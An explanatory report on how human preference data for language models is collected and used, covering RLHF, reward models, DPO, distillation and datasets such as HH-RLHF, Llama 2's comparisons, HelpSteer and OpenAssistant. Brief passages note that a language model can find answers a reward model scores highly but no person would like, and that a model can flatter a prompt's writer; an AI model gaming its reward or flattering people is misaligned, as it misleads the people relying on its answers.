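# Human preference data for open language models: how it is collected, its quality and cost, and how it compares with distillation

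## What preference data is and how language models are trained on it

Preference data is a record of choices between answers. Its basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the better answer. A human annotator, paid or unpaid, usually gives the label. When a language model gives it, researchers call it AI feedback. Developers use preference pairs as part of post-training, which is all the training that turns a language model that can only continue text into an assistant that answers requests.

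### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, so it continues a prompt, often without answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?". A base model might extend the pattern with the same question about Germany and then Italy, while a tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

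The historical pattern for getting from one to the other is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the work. OpenAI had already gone through the same sequence on a narrower task, as OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* sets out: an initial model, human comparisons, a reward model, then reinforcement learning. InstructGPT extended it to the mixed requests that customers typed into OpenAI's test interface. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, supplied the human data for three stages:

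1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. Contractors ranked several model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second model learned to predict their rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and training raised the scores that the second model gave to its answers. No person labelled anything in this stage.

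The last two stages together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. OpenAI took this to mean that tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

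SFT is the simplest stage. For each example, training lowers −log p(answer | prompt), where p is the probability the model gives to the example answer. This adjusts the model token by token towards one particular text. Comparisons add something SFT lacks, an example of an answer to avoid. Lambert describes RLHF as working on whole responses, with information about the worse one as well as the better one.

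### Why developers collect comparisons

Judging an answer is easier than writing one. Someone who could not write a clear explanation of a tax rule can often tell which of two explanations is clearer. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Comparisons also cover requests that have no right answer, such as a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. When there is a right answer, a program can sometimes label the pair without an annotator, for instance by checking whether a reply used only lower-case letters as the prompt asked.

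This advantage may not carry over from people to language models. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may need more computation to compare two answers than to write one, because it has to process both answers as input.

Annotators can express a preference in several ways. A rating scores one answer alone, say from 1 to 5. A ranking compares answers, often on a graded scale that also records how much better the preferred one is. Some scales allow a tie, while the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its model Claude forced a choice. Lambert notes that most developers reduce these judgments to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

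The chosen answer may still be wrong. If both answers to a history question give a false date, the annotator picks one of them anyway, and it enters the dataset as the better answer. An annotator can also miss an error, or follow instructions that prioritize another quality over accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, such as summarization, their tuned models still made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

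Since no answer key exists for most pairs, researchers usually check labels by asking whether annotators agree. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters the annotators, because two people tossing coins over pairs of answers would agree half the time. Kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

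InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, then κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, which is a little under halfway between chance agreement (κ of 0) and perfect agreement (κ of 1).

Chance agreement depends on the number of labels and how often annotators use each one. If two annotators both chose the first answer 80% of the time out of habit, they would agree by chance on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 73% agreement would give a κ of only 0.16. With three labels used equally often (first, second, tie), chance agreement falls to 33% and κ rises to 0.60. This makes percentages from studies with different label sets hard to compare directly. Neither percentage agreement nor κ shows whether the chosen answers are true, since two annotators can agree on the same false answer.

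### The reward model

Annotators can label only a tiny fraction of the answers a model might write. A reward model extends their judgments to the rest. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number that predicts how much people would like the answer. Developers usually start from the SFT model and replace or extend its last layer so that it outputs a score instead of a word. The reward model can be smaller than the model it helps train. OpenAI used reward models with 6 billion parameters throughout, partly to save computation and partly because training reward models with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

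The annotators supplied choices, though, and the reward model has to produce scores. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the annotator did prefer A, the loss for that pair is

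loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose the scores are 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B. The difference of 1.0 gives a predicted probability of 0.73 that a person prefers A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31; if the annotator chose B, it is 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69 whichever answer the annotator chose. Training changes the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

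The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 give the same 0.73 as any other pair one point apart. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues had to shift their scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0. A pair of false answers also contributes to the loss in the same way as a pair of true ones, because the label cannot mark both as bad.

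Giving each response a single score also implies a consistent ranking. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.73, and B to C with probability 0.73, the formula requires that they prefer A to C with probability 0.88. Real preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. Lambert makes the broader complaint that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and the annotator's culture.

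How much a reward model learns from a given amount of labelling depends partly on how the pairs are grouped and whether training uses the strength of each preference. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields between six and 36 pairs. Because these pairs overlap heavily, the reward model overfitted (it memorized its examples at the expense of new ones) after a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent. They instead processed all pairs from one prompt together. Meta's Llama 2 added the strength of preference to the loss as a margin, requiring a wider gap in score where the annotator saw a wider gap in quality. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it.

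The resulting predictor is useful but far from exact. In a test that split the contract labelers into groups, InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labelers.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

In the last stage the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT used PPO (proximal policy optimization). The goal is to make the following as large as possible, on average over prompts x and over the answers y that the model writes:

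r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model, normally the SFT model, assigned to it. The first term rewards answers that the reward model scores highly. The second term penalizes drift, and it grows as the model assigns more probability to answers that the starting model would rarely have written. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model.

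For example, suppose an answer scores 2.0 and training has made it about 148 times more probable than it was at the start. The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 148, which is about 5. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 and the net score is 1.5, while with β at 0.5, the penalty is 2.5 and the net score is −0.5.

Training penalizes the language model for moving far from its starting point because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text annotators compared. Far from such text, the language model can find answers that score well but that no person would like. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and stops the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

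RLHF made the InstructGPT models worse at some public language tests, so OpenAI added a term to the final objective that mixed in some of the original next-token training. This reversed most of the decline, and OpenAI found that it worked better than raising β.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF in this form requires a separate reward model and a language model that keeps writing new answers during training, which makes it expensive and often unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on the preference pairs directly. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward r, the model that best satisfies the objective above has a known form:

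π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The factor Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x). Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only their difference. It cancels. With A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one, what remains is the DPO loss:

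loss = −log σ( β · log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β · log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] )

The first logarithm measures how much more probable the chosen answer has become since the start of training, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls when the first grows relative to the second. The outer function −log σ is the same as in the reward model's loss, with β times each logarithm in place of a score. The loss has no separate term to limit drift from the starting model because, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), including that model in the ratios imposes the constraint implicitly.

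A large β keeps the model near its start because a small shift is enough to lower the loss, though this is less obvious here than in RLHF. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. To reach the 0.31 of the earlier example, the difference inside σ must be 1.0. With β at 0.5, the model must shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 7. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which is about 5% per token when spread over a 200-token answer.

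Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It gives more weight to pairs the model orders wrongly and almost none to pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

### On-policy data

The answers in a preference pair and the label on them can come from different sources. The term "on-policy" describes the source of the answers. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained, and on-policy answers are the ones it wrote. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines the term strictly, counting only answers from the current version of the model. Under this definition, an answer from last week's version was on-policy when it was written but no longer is, even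 if it is labelled again. Developers often use the term more loosely, to include answers from a closely related model such as the SFT version that training started from. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were on-policy in this looser sense.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy learning to watching a chess grandmaster, who makes excellent moves in positions that a novice rarely reaches, and on-policy learning to playing one's own games.

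Reusing a public preference dataset creates a mismatch, because its answers usually come from a different model than the one being trained. When the original SFT model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their starting model on the chosen answers, to bring it closer to the text in the pairs, and then apply DPO.

### Three forms of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or token probabilities of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. It takes three forms.

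The most direct form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's answers. This is the same as the first stage of InstructGPT, except that a model writes the answers instead of contractors, and it requires only the teacher's text. If the developer can also see the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token, the student can learn to match those, which carry more information than the one token the teacher wrote.

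A student model can also learn from the preferences of a stronger teacher model. The teacher compares two answers and labels the better one, and the student is then trained using a reward model or DPO, as with human labels. Sharma and colleagues call a model that writes answers a teacher and a model that compares them a critic, though one strong model can do both.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token. In the usual kind of distillation, according to *Miles v0.1* (2026), the student trains on text it "would rarely produce on its own".

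### Open-weight and fully open models

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, can be downloaded by anyone. Its developer may not have published the training data. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so outsiders can inspect the examples and repeat the training. Users can run and further tune both kinds on their own machines. With weights alone, however, outsiders cannot see which answers the annotators compared or what instructions they followed.

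A release can be open at one stage and closed at another. The Allen Institute for AI published its full post-training recipe, Tülu 3, including the data, but applied it to Llama 3.1, a base model whose weights Meta released without the training text. Human preference data is among the parts that developers release least often. According to Lambert, very few open models come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the best examples.

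## Dataset records: preferences bought from paid annotators

Most public knowledge about paid preference data comes from three developers. Anthropic released HH-RLHF ("HH" stands for "helpful and harmless"), the first open set of human comparisons covering general requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers produced it. Meta bought almost nine times as many comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models and never released them, but *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives detailed statistics. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series is the main recent source of open data. It has two comparison sets, the first described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) and the second, larger one in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

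| | HH-RLHF | Llama 2 | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | about 162,000 | 1,418,091 | 7,118 after filtering | 40,476 after filtering |
| Source of prompts | the annotators | the annotators | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT users |
| Source of answers | Anthropic's models | Meta's models | several models | 17 models |
| Who labels | the prompt's writer | the prompt's writer | 3 to 5 other people | 3 to 5 other people |
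| Options | 8, no tie | 8, no tie | 6, or "neither" | 6, or "neither" |
| Open | yes | no | yes | yes |

### How a paid collection runs

The buyer first needs prompts. Anthropic's and Meta's annotators wrote their own, and Meta asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones as its models improved. NVIDIA took prompts from real conversations. HelpSteer2 used ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users had volunteered. HelpSteer3 added WildChat, a newer log of a million chats, and sampled it by topic and complexity. Real prompts become outdated, however. The ShareGPT prompts date from before April 2023, and NVIDIA's researchers suspect that people asked for simpler things then because the models were weaker.

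Next the buyer chooses which models will answer. Anthropic and Meta used the models they were training, so their data was on-policy in the loose sense. NVIDIA wanted anyone to be able to use HelpSteer3 commercially, so it chose 17 models that had suitable licences or, for two Mistral models, a special agreement. Two different models answered each prompt. The drawback is that the data is off-policy for most developers who reuse it.

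Written guidelines define what "better" means. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2 put following the instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators may call one answer "slightly better" only if the two are equal on the first two qualities, and should prefer the shorter one if the two are equal on everything. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA also told the annotators who judged code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed common style rules.

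Some buyers screen the annotators who will apply these rules. Ouyang and colleagues tested applicants' ability to recognize harmful output and their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. The developers of the Polish models in *PLLuM* (2025) hired outside annotators through a competitive tender and gave applicants a series of qualifying tasks. Other buyers keep testing annotators after hiring them. In the data collection that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes, 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase were attention tests. The project removed anyone who failed two, and it moved a queue of tasks to the main phase only after annotators had passed 85% of the tests in that queue.

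The annotator then works at a screen that shows the conversation, two answers and a scale, often with a box for a written reason. Writing reasons takes time, but it makes careless labelling easier to spot. The same project required them for 28% of its main-phase labels. The buyer then filters the returned labels.

### Design choices on the labelling screen

**Ratings or comparisons.** Two answers can both deserve 3 out of 5 even though people like one more. NVIDIA collected both ratings and comparisons for HelpSteer2, and when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. Ratings, however, show when both answers are bad. Developers can also use a reward model trained on ratings to discard every example below a fixed score, which the relative scores of a Bradley-Terry model do not allow. PLLuM's developers collected both ratings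 and rankings.

**Points on the scale.** More points let annotators record how strongly they prefer an answer. Meta offered four strengths in each direction: significantly better, better, slightly better, and "negligibly better / unsure". Its reward model predicted the annotator's choice more accurately when the preference was stronger. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, it was right 80.7% of the time for "significantly better", then 67.5%, 60.9% and 54.7% for the weaker strengths.

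**Ties.** All three developers forced annotators to choose between responses. NVIDIA did this to prevent noncommittal answers and make annotators look harder for small differences. But annotators had to choose even when they saw no difference, and Meta's weakest option worked much like a tie, judging by the 54.7%. To deal partly with ties afterwards, Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference strength, and NVIDIA left those with an average near zero out of training. Meta did offer "about the same" as an option when evaluating finished models.

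In HH-RLHF, the annotator chose between two answers at each turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. This is efficient, but each choice determines what the later turns are about. NVIDIA collected labels only for the last answer in a conversation. It replaced the earlier ChatGPT answers with text from its permitted models, so a user's follow-up question could refer to something that was not in the new answer. The researchers read about a hundred such conversations and judged the problem rare.

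**Who labels.** The person who wrote a prompt knows best what they wanted, but a model can also flatter them. Lambert asks whether someone else should choose the better response, a question he traces to the researcher John Schulman. Separate labellers make live conversations impractical, because the writer would have to wait for their decision before sending each new message. However, it is easy to have several of them judge the same pair of responses, which the HelpSteer filtering depends on.

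### HH-RLHF

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic began by inviting US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to chat with the company's models. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations, kept the people who wrote with sophistication and variety, and later vetted workers from Upwork in a similar way. They guessed that good writers would also be good judges, and did not screen anyone on the labels they gave. They also left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the workers' intuition. They hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make the dataset as useful as a smaller one that was checked more closely.

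When the researchers checked the labels, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a κ of 0.26, compared with 0.46 among InstructGPT's labelers. The researchers had told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred answers containing broken web links.

For the harmlessness half of the dataset, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of the two, so the conversation continued from the worse answer. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommended that other developers let the conversation continue from the better answer.

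The answers came from three generations of models. The first produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. In the second, a reward model picked the best answer to show the worker, usually from 16 candidates, which added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. The last 22,000 comparisons, all on helpfulness, used answers from RLHF models that Anthropic updated roughly every week for five weeks. The later answers scored higher on Anthropic's own reward model, though the workforce also changed during the project and probably improved.

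Like most developers, Anthropic discarded the strength of each preference before training. It trained its reward models first on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then on the crowdworkers' preferences, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025).

Hopes for the wisdom of the crowd have not held up well. NVIDIA found that reward models trained on HH-RLHF scored no more than 60% on a set of hard chat comparisons, where random guessing would score 50%. The same starting model scored above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2's ratings. Noisy labels are one likely reason, but HH-RLHF's answers also came from older and weaker models, so the gap does not reflect label quality alone.

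### Llama 2

Meta first paid people to write example answers. It stopped at 27,540, after a manual check of 180 examples suggested that the fine-tuned model's own answers were often as good as the human ones. It then put more of its annotation effort into comparisons. Each annotator wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two variants of the model, sampled with different amounts of randomness. Meta preferred pairs to longer rankings because it wanted as many different prompts as possible.

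Annotators compared answers for helpfulness and for safety under separate guidelines, and Meta trained a reward model for each. In the safety set, annotators chose a safe answer over an unsafe one in 18% of pairs, both answers were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta excluded every pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, putting its own view of safety ahead of the annotator's preference.

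The data arrived in 14 weekly batches, growing from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. Meta kept buying comparisons because each round of training made the model's answers less like those already compared. As the answers improved, the labels became less informative, with a growing share of comparisons rated "negligibly better / unsure" and fewer rated "significantly better". Even so, Touvron and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy was still rising with more data when they stopped collecting it.

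Meta also used the open preference datasets of the time, including HH-RLHF, though outside developers could not use Meta's data. It started with the open sets while waiting for its own labels, saw no harm from them, and kept them in the mixture.

### HelpSteer2-Preference

NVIDIA took the opposite approach to Anthropic's, with fewer pairs and more labels on each. The process had six steps:

1. The data company Scale AI gave each task, a prompt with two answers, to three to five annotators working independently.
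2. Each annotator rated both answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.
3. The annotator then picked one of seven options. Six of them compare the answers and carry scores: −3, −2 and −1 mean that Response 1 is much better, better or slightly better, and 1, 2 and 3 mean the same for Response 2. The seventh is "Neither response is valid". The annotator also wrote a reason.
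4. NVIDIA set aside the "neither" labels, kept the three remaining labels that were closest together, and rounded their average to a whole number.
5. It dropped the 10% of tasks where those three labels were more than two points apart, which left 9,125.
6. It excluded the 22% of these whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training and 352 for validation.

The seventh option, "neither", lets annotators avoid naming a winner when both answers are false. In one example from the guidelines, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. Both answers are wrong by several hours, so annotators should choose "neither". They are meant to use this option only for egregious cases, but many flawed pairs still get a winner.

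NVIDIA drops a task with the labels [−3, −1, 2, 3] because the three closest, [−1, 2, 3], span four points. Without the spread rule, the average of those three, 1.33, would round to 1, and the pair would enter the dataset with Response 2 marked as slightly better, even though two of the four annotators preferred Response 1. The labels [−1, −1, 1] pass the spread rule, but their average of −0.33 rounds to zero, so NVIDIA drops that task at the next step.

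The spread rule never excludes a task with five valid labels, because at least three must favour the same response, and three labels on one side are never more than two points apart. If the labels are [−3, −3, 1, 2, 2], the filter keeps [1, 2, 2] and records that Response 2 is better. The final label does not reflect the two people who thought Response 1 was much better.

The annotators' written reasons give some idea of what they paid attention to. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons, and 77.5% mentioned helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 23.6% length, and 5.9% style, such as friendliness or humour. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance had focused annotators on substance, but annotators may equally have written reasons they knew the guidelines would accept. Annotators also preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%.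 This could be because the stronger models' responses appeared second more often, or because annotators tended to favour the answer they read last.

### Weighted κ before and after filtering

Ordinary κ counts any two different labels as a full disagreement. On a scale of strengths this is too harsh, since −3 and −2 are nearly the same opinion. Weighted κ counts disagreements by size:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap between two annotators' labels) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

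If the gap is the difference between the scores, then squaring it means that labels of −3 and 3 contribute 36, and labels of −1 and 1 contribute 4. Labels of −3 and −1 also contribute 4, although those two annotators agree on the winner and the annotators who chose −1 and 1 do not. Weighted κ is therefore not comparable with the plain κ computed earlier for InstructGPT.

NVIDIA's raw labels had a weighted κ of 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. Keeping the three closest labels for each task and dropping tasks whose labels were widely spread raised it to 0.843. Excluding tasks whose labels averaged zero raised it to 0.878.

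This rise came from filtering, since nobody changed a label. NVIDIA removed the labels that disagreed and then the tasks that remained in dispute, which necessarily raises agreement among the rest. Even random labels would score high after this filtering. If three annotators each chose one of the six scores by rolling a die, 60 of the 216 possible results would pass the spread rule, and 54 of those would also pass the zero rule. In all 54, the three annotators would favour the same response. Their weighted κ would be 0.86, or 0.77 if the step from −1 to 1 counts as one place instead of two. The filtered figure of 0.878 is therefore weak evidence of careful labelling. The raw 0.489 is better evidence, because random labels would have scored about 0 before filtering.

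Filtering can still improve training data. Wang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each have a known better answer. Their reward model scored 93.7 with the full filter, 92.7 when they put back the tasks with widely spread labels, and 92.3 when they also used all the labels instead of the closest three. However, RewardBench mostly contains pairs with a clear winner, so it cannot measure what a reward model loses by never training on questions that divide people.

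### Ratings against comparisons as training data

HelpSteer2 has ratings and comparisons for the same answers, which allowed the first fair test of the two formats. For the ratings, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict the helpfulness score. For the comparisons, they used the Bradley-Terry loss in three versions, which treat the strength of preference m (1, 2 or 3) differently:

- ordinary: −log σ(r(A) − r(B))
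- margin, as in Llama 2: −log σ(r(A) − r(B) − m)
- scaled: −m · log σ(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, and annotators rated the chosen answer much better (m = 3). The ordinary loss is 0.31. The margin loss is 2.13, which is high for a reward model that already ranks the pair correctly. The scaled loss is 0.94, the same as if the pair appeared three times in the data.

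| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings turned into pairs (scaled) | 92.9 |
| Ratings, then comparisons (scaled) | 93.7 |

The formats performed about equally well once the comparison loss used preference strength effectively. The margin did not help here, and in Meta's test it had raised average accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.0%. The last two rows suggest that comparisons contain information the ratings lack. Further training on real comparisons improved the ratings model, but further training on pairs derived from the ratings did not.

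These differences are small and come from a single benchmark. Wang and colleagues also saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, which favours versions that scored well by chance. The safer conclusion is that neither format is clearly superior, rather than that one leads by half a point. A model trained to write out the annotators' reasons scored 88.1, lower than the 90.0 scored by the same kind of model trained only to name the winner.

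### HelpSteer3-Preference

Most earlier open sets contained only English, and HelpSteer2-Preference also left out code. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 comparisons: 18,638 general, 8,857 on code, 8,063 in languages other than English, and 4,918 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They cover 14 programming and 13 natural languages. Python makes up 38% of the code part and Chinese 30% of the multilingual part.

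NVIDIA needed annotators who could judge harder tasks, so it required a relevant degree for STEM, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for each language. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. Scale AI managed most of the annotators, and the company Translated managed the multilingual part. NVIDIA excluded unsafe requests and told annotators to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice. A model can therefore learn little about safety from this dataset, unlike from HH-RLHF and Meta's data.

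The filter was nearly the same as before, but a single "neither" label now removed a task. Wang and colleagues report a weighted κ of 0.890 overall, with 0.857 for the multilingual part and between 0.894 and 0.897 for the others. They compare the overall figure with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but that number excludes tasks that average zero, which the new figure includes. With those tasks included, HelpSteer2-Preference scores 0.843, so the improvement is larger than their comparison suggests. All of these figures were calculated after filtering, so they don't measure how well annotators agreed before it.

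The two companies' annotators also used the scale differently. Scale AI's tended to call one answer "better", while Translated's hedged more often, and their average ratings clustered around zero. The researchers suggest that the companies may have trained annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar answers. If training explains the difference, "slightly better" does not mean the same thing throughout the dataset.

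To test the data, Wang and colleagues used different parts of it to train reward models from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They considered RewardBench nearly saturated, so they used two harder benchmarks. RM-Bench pairs correct answers with versions containing a planted error and varies their length and formatting. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

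| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual part | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| General, STEM and code | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Code only | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| Best earlier published reward model | 70.1 | 64.3 |

The best scores beat the earlier records by about ten points, but the new labels account for only part of the gain. Training the newer starting model on the old HelpSteer2 comparisons gives scores of 77.3 and 68.6. Using the full new dataset, which is more than four times as large, raises these scores by 1.2 and 0.3 points. The record scores come from two different reward models, each trained on part of the data.

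Combining the parts may hurt because reward models trained on them handle answer length differently. The multilingual and English models both picked a short correct answer over a short wrong one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was long, the multilingual model was still right in 78.3% of cases, but the English model in only 59.8%. The instructions to annotators also affected the results. The model trained only on code did poorly on the code questions in both benchmarks, which reward only correctness, whereas NVIDIA had asked annotators to value comments and style as well.

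Wang and colleagues then used the reward models for reinforcement learning on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and measured the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with a GPT-4 model as judge. Training with the English reward model raised the score from 62.4 to 87.0. NVIDIA's previous reward model, built on HelpSteer2, raised it to 80.7. The multilingual model, which had the highest RM-Bench score of the three, raised it only to 69.8.

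## Dataset records: preferences given by volunteers, voters and survey participants

Developers can also collect preferences without buying them from an annotation company. Some people volunteer for an open project, some vote in exchange for free use of a chatbot, and some upvote Reddit comments for reasons unrelated to AI. These sources can produce a lot of data cheaply, but the developer has little control over who judges the answers or how carefully. Survey projects regain some of that control by recruiting people with known backgrounds, but they usually have to pay participants.

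### Volunteers: OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant was a project to create open training data for assistants. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 small tasks for the project. The volunteers wrote both sides of nearly every conversation, playing the user in some tasks and the assistant in others.

The data is organized as trees. One volunteer writes a prompt, several others each write a reply, and more volunteers respond to those replies. Any path down from the first prompt is a complete conversation. Each task adds only one message or judgment, so even someone who leaves after five minutes contributes something usable. Writing prompts was so popular that the site used a lottery to choose which ones to extend into trees.

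Volunteers rated single messages on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness, and ranked competing replies to the same message. To merge conflicting rankings, Köpf and colleagues used a variant of Tideman's method, a voting procedure that finds the majority's choice for each pair of replies and accepts the strongest majorities first, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. If most volunteers preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, the method discards the weakest of the three results, so the published ranking is consistent.

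Volunteers were not paid, but the site awarded them points and published leaderboards. A reply earned extra points if others ranked it highly and lost points if they marked it as spam. Moderators could delete a user's messages, and a "Trollboard" showed them which users had the most negative labels and reports. An automatic toxicity detector gave the deleted messages an average score of 4.6%, compared with 1.0% for those that stayed. Both averages are low, but moderators may also have deleted messages for bad grammar or false statements, which would lower the average for deleted messages.

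The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Of its 66,497 conversation trees, only 10,968 are complete, and 52,159 have nothing beyond an opening prompt. English and Spanish dominate, Spanish because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicized the project.

Köpf and colleagues report that 89.1% of contributors were male and that the median age was 26. These figures appear to come from a survey that 270 people answered after an announcement on the project's chat server, so they describe the most active members better than the whole group. A small number of contributors produced a large share of the data.

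The data's main weakness for training reward models is that volunteers mostly ranked replies written by people, whereas InstructGPT's contractors ranked replies written by models. When Köpf and colleagues trained models on their data, RLHF outperformed SFT on some benchmarks but not others, and they suspect this difference is part of the reason.

### Donated chats: ShareLM

ShareGPT, which supplied the prompts for HelpSteer2, collected over 400,000 ChatGPT conversations from volunteers and published about 90,000 before its programming interface closed. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a Chrome plugin intended to make such donations continuous. The plugin records chats on supported websites that host open models and keeps each chat on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can delete it. It then uploads the chat to a server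 that removes names, addresses and phone numbers. Users can add their age, country and gender.

They can also give a thumbs up or down to a whole chat or, on some sites, to a single response, but these ratings don't produce preference pairs.

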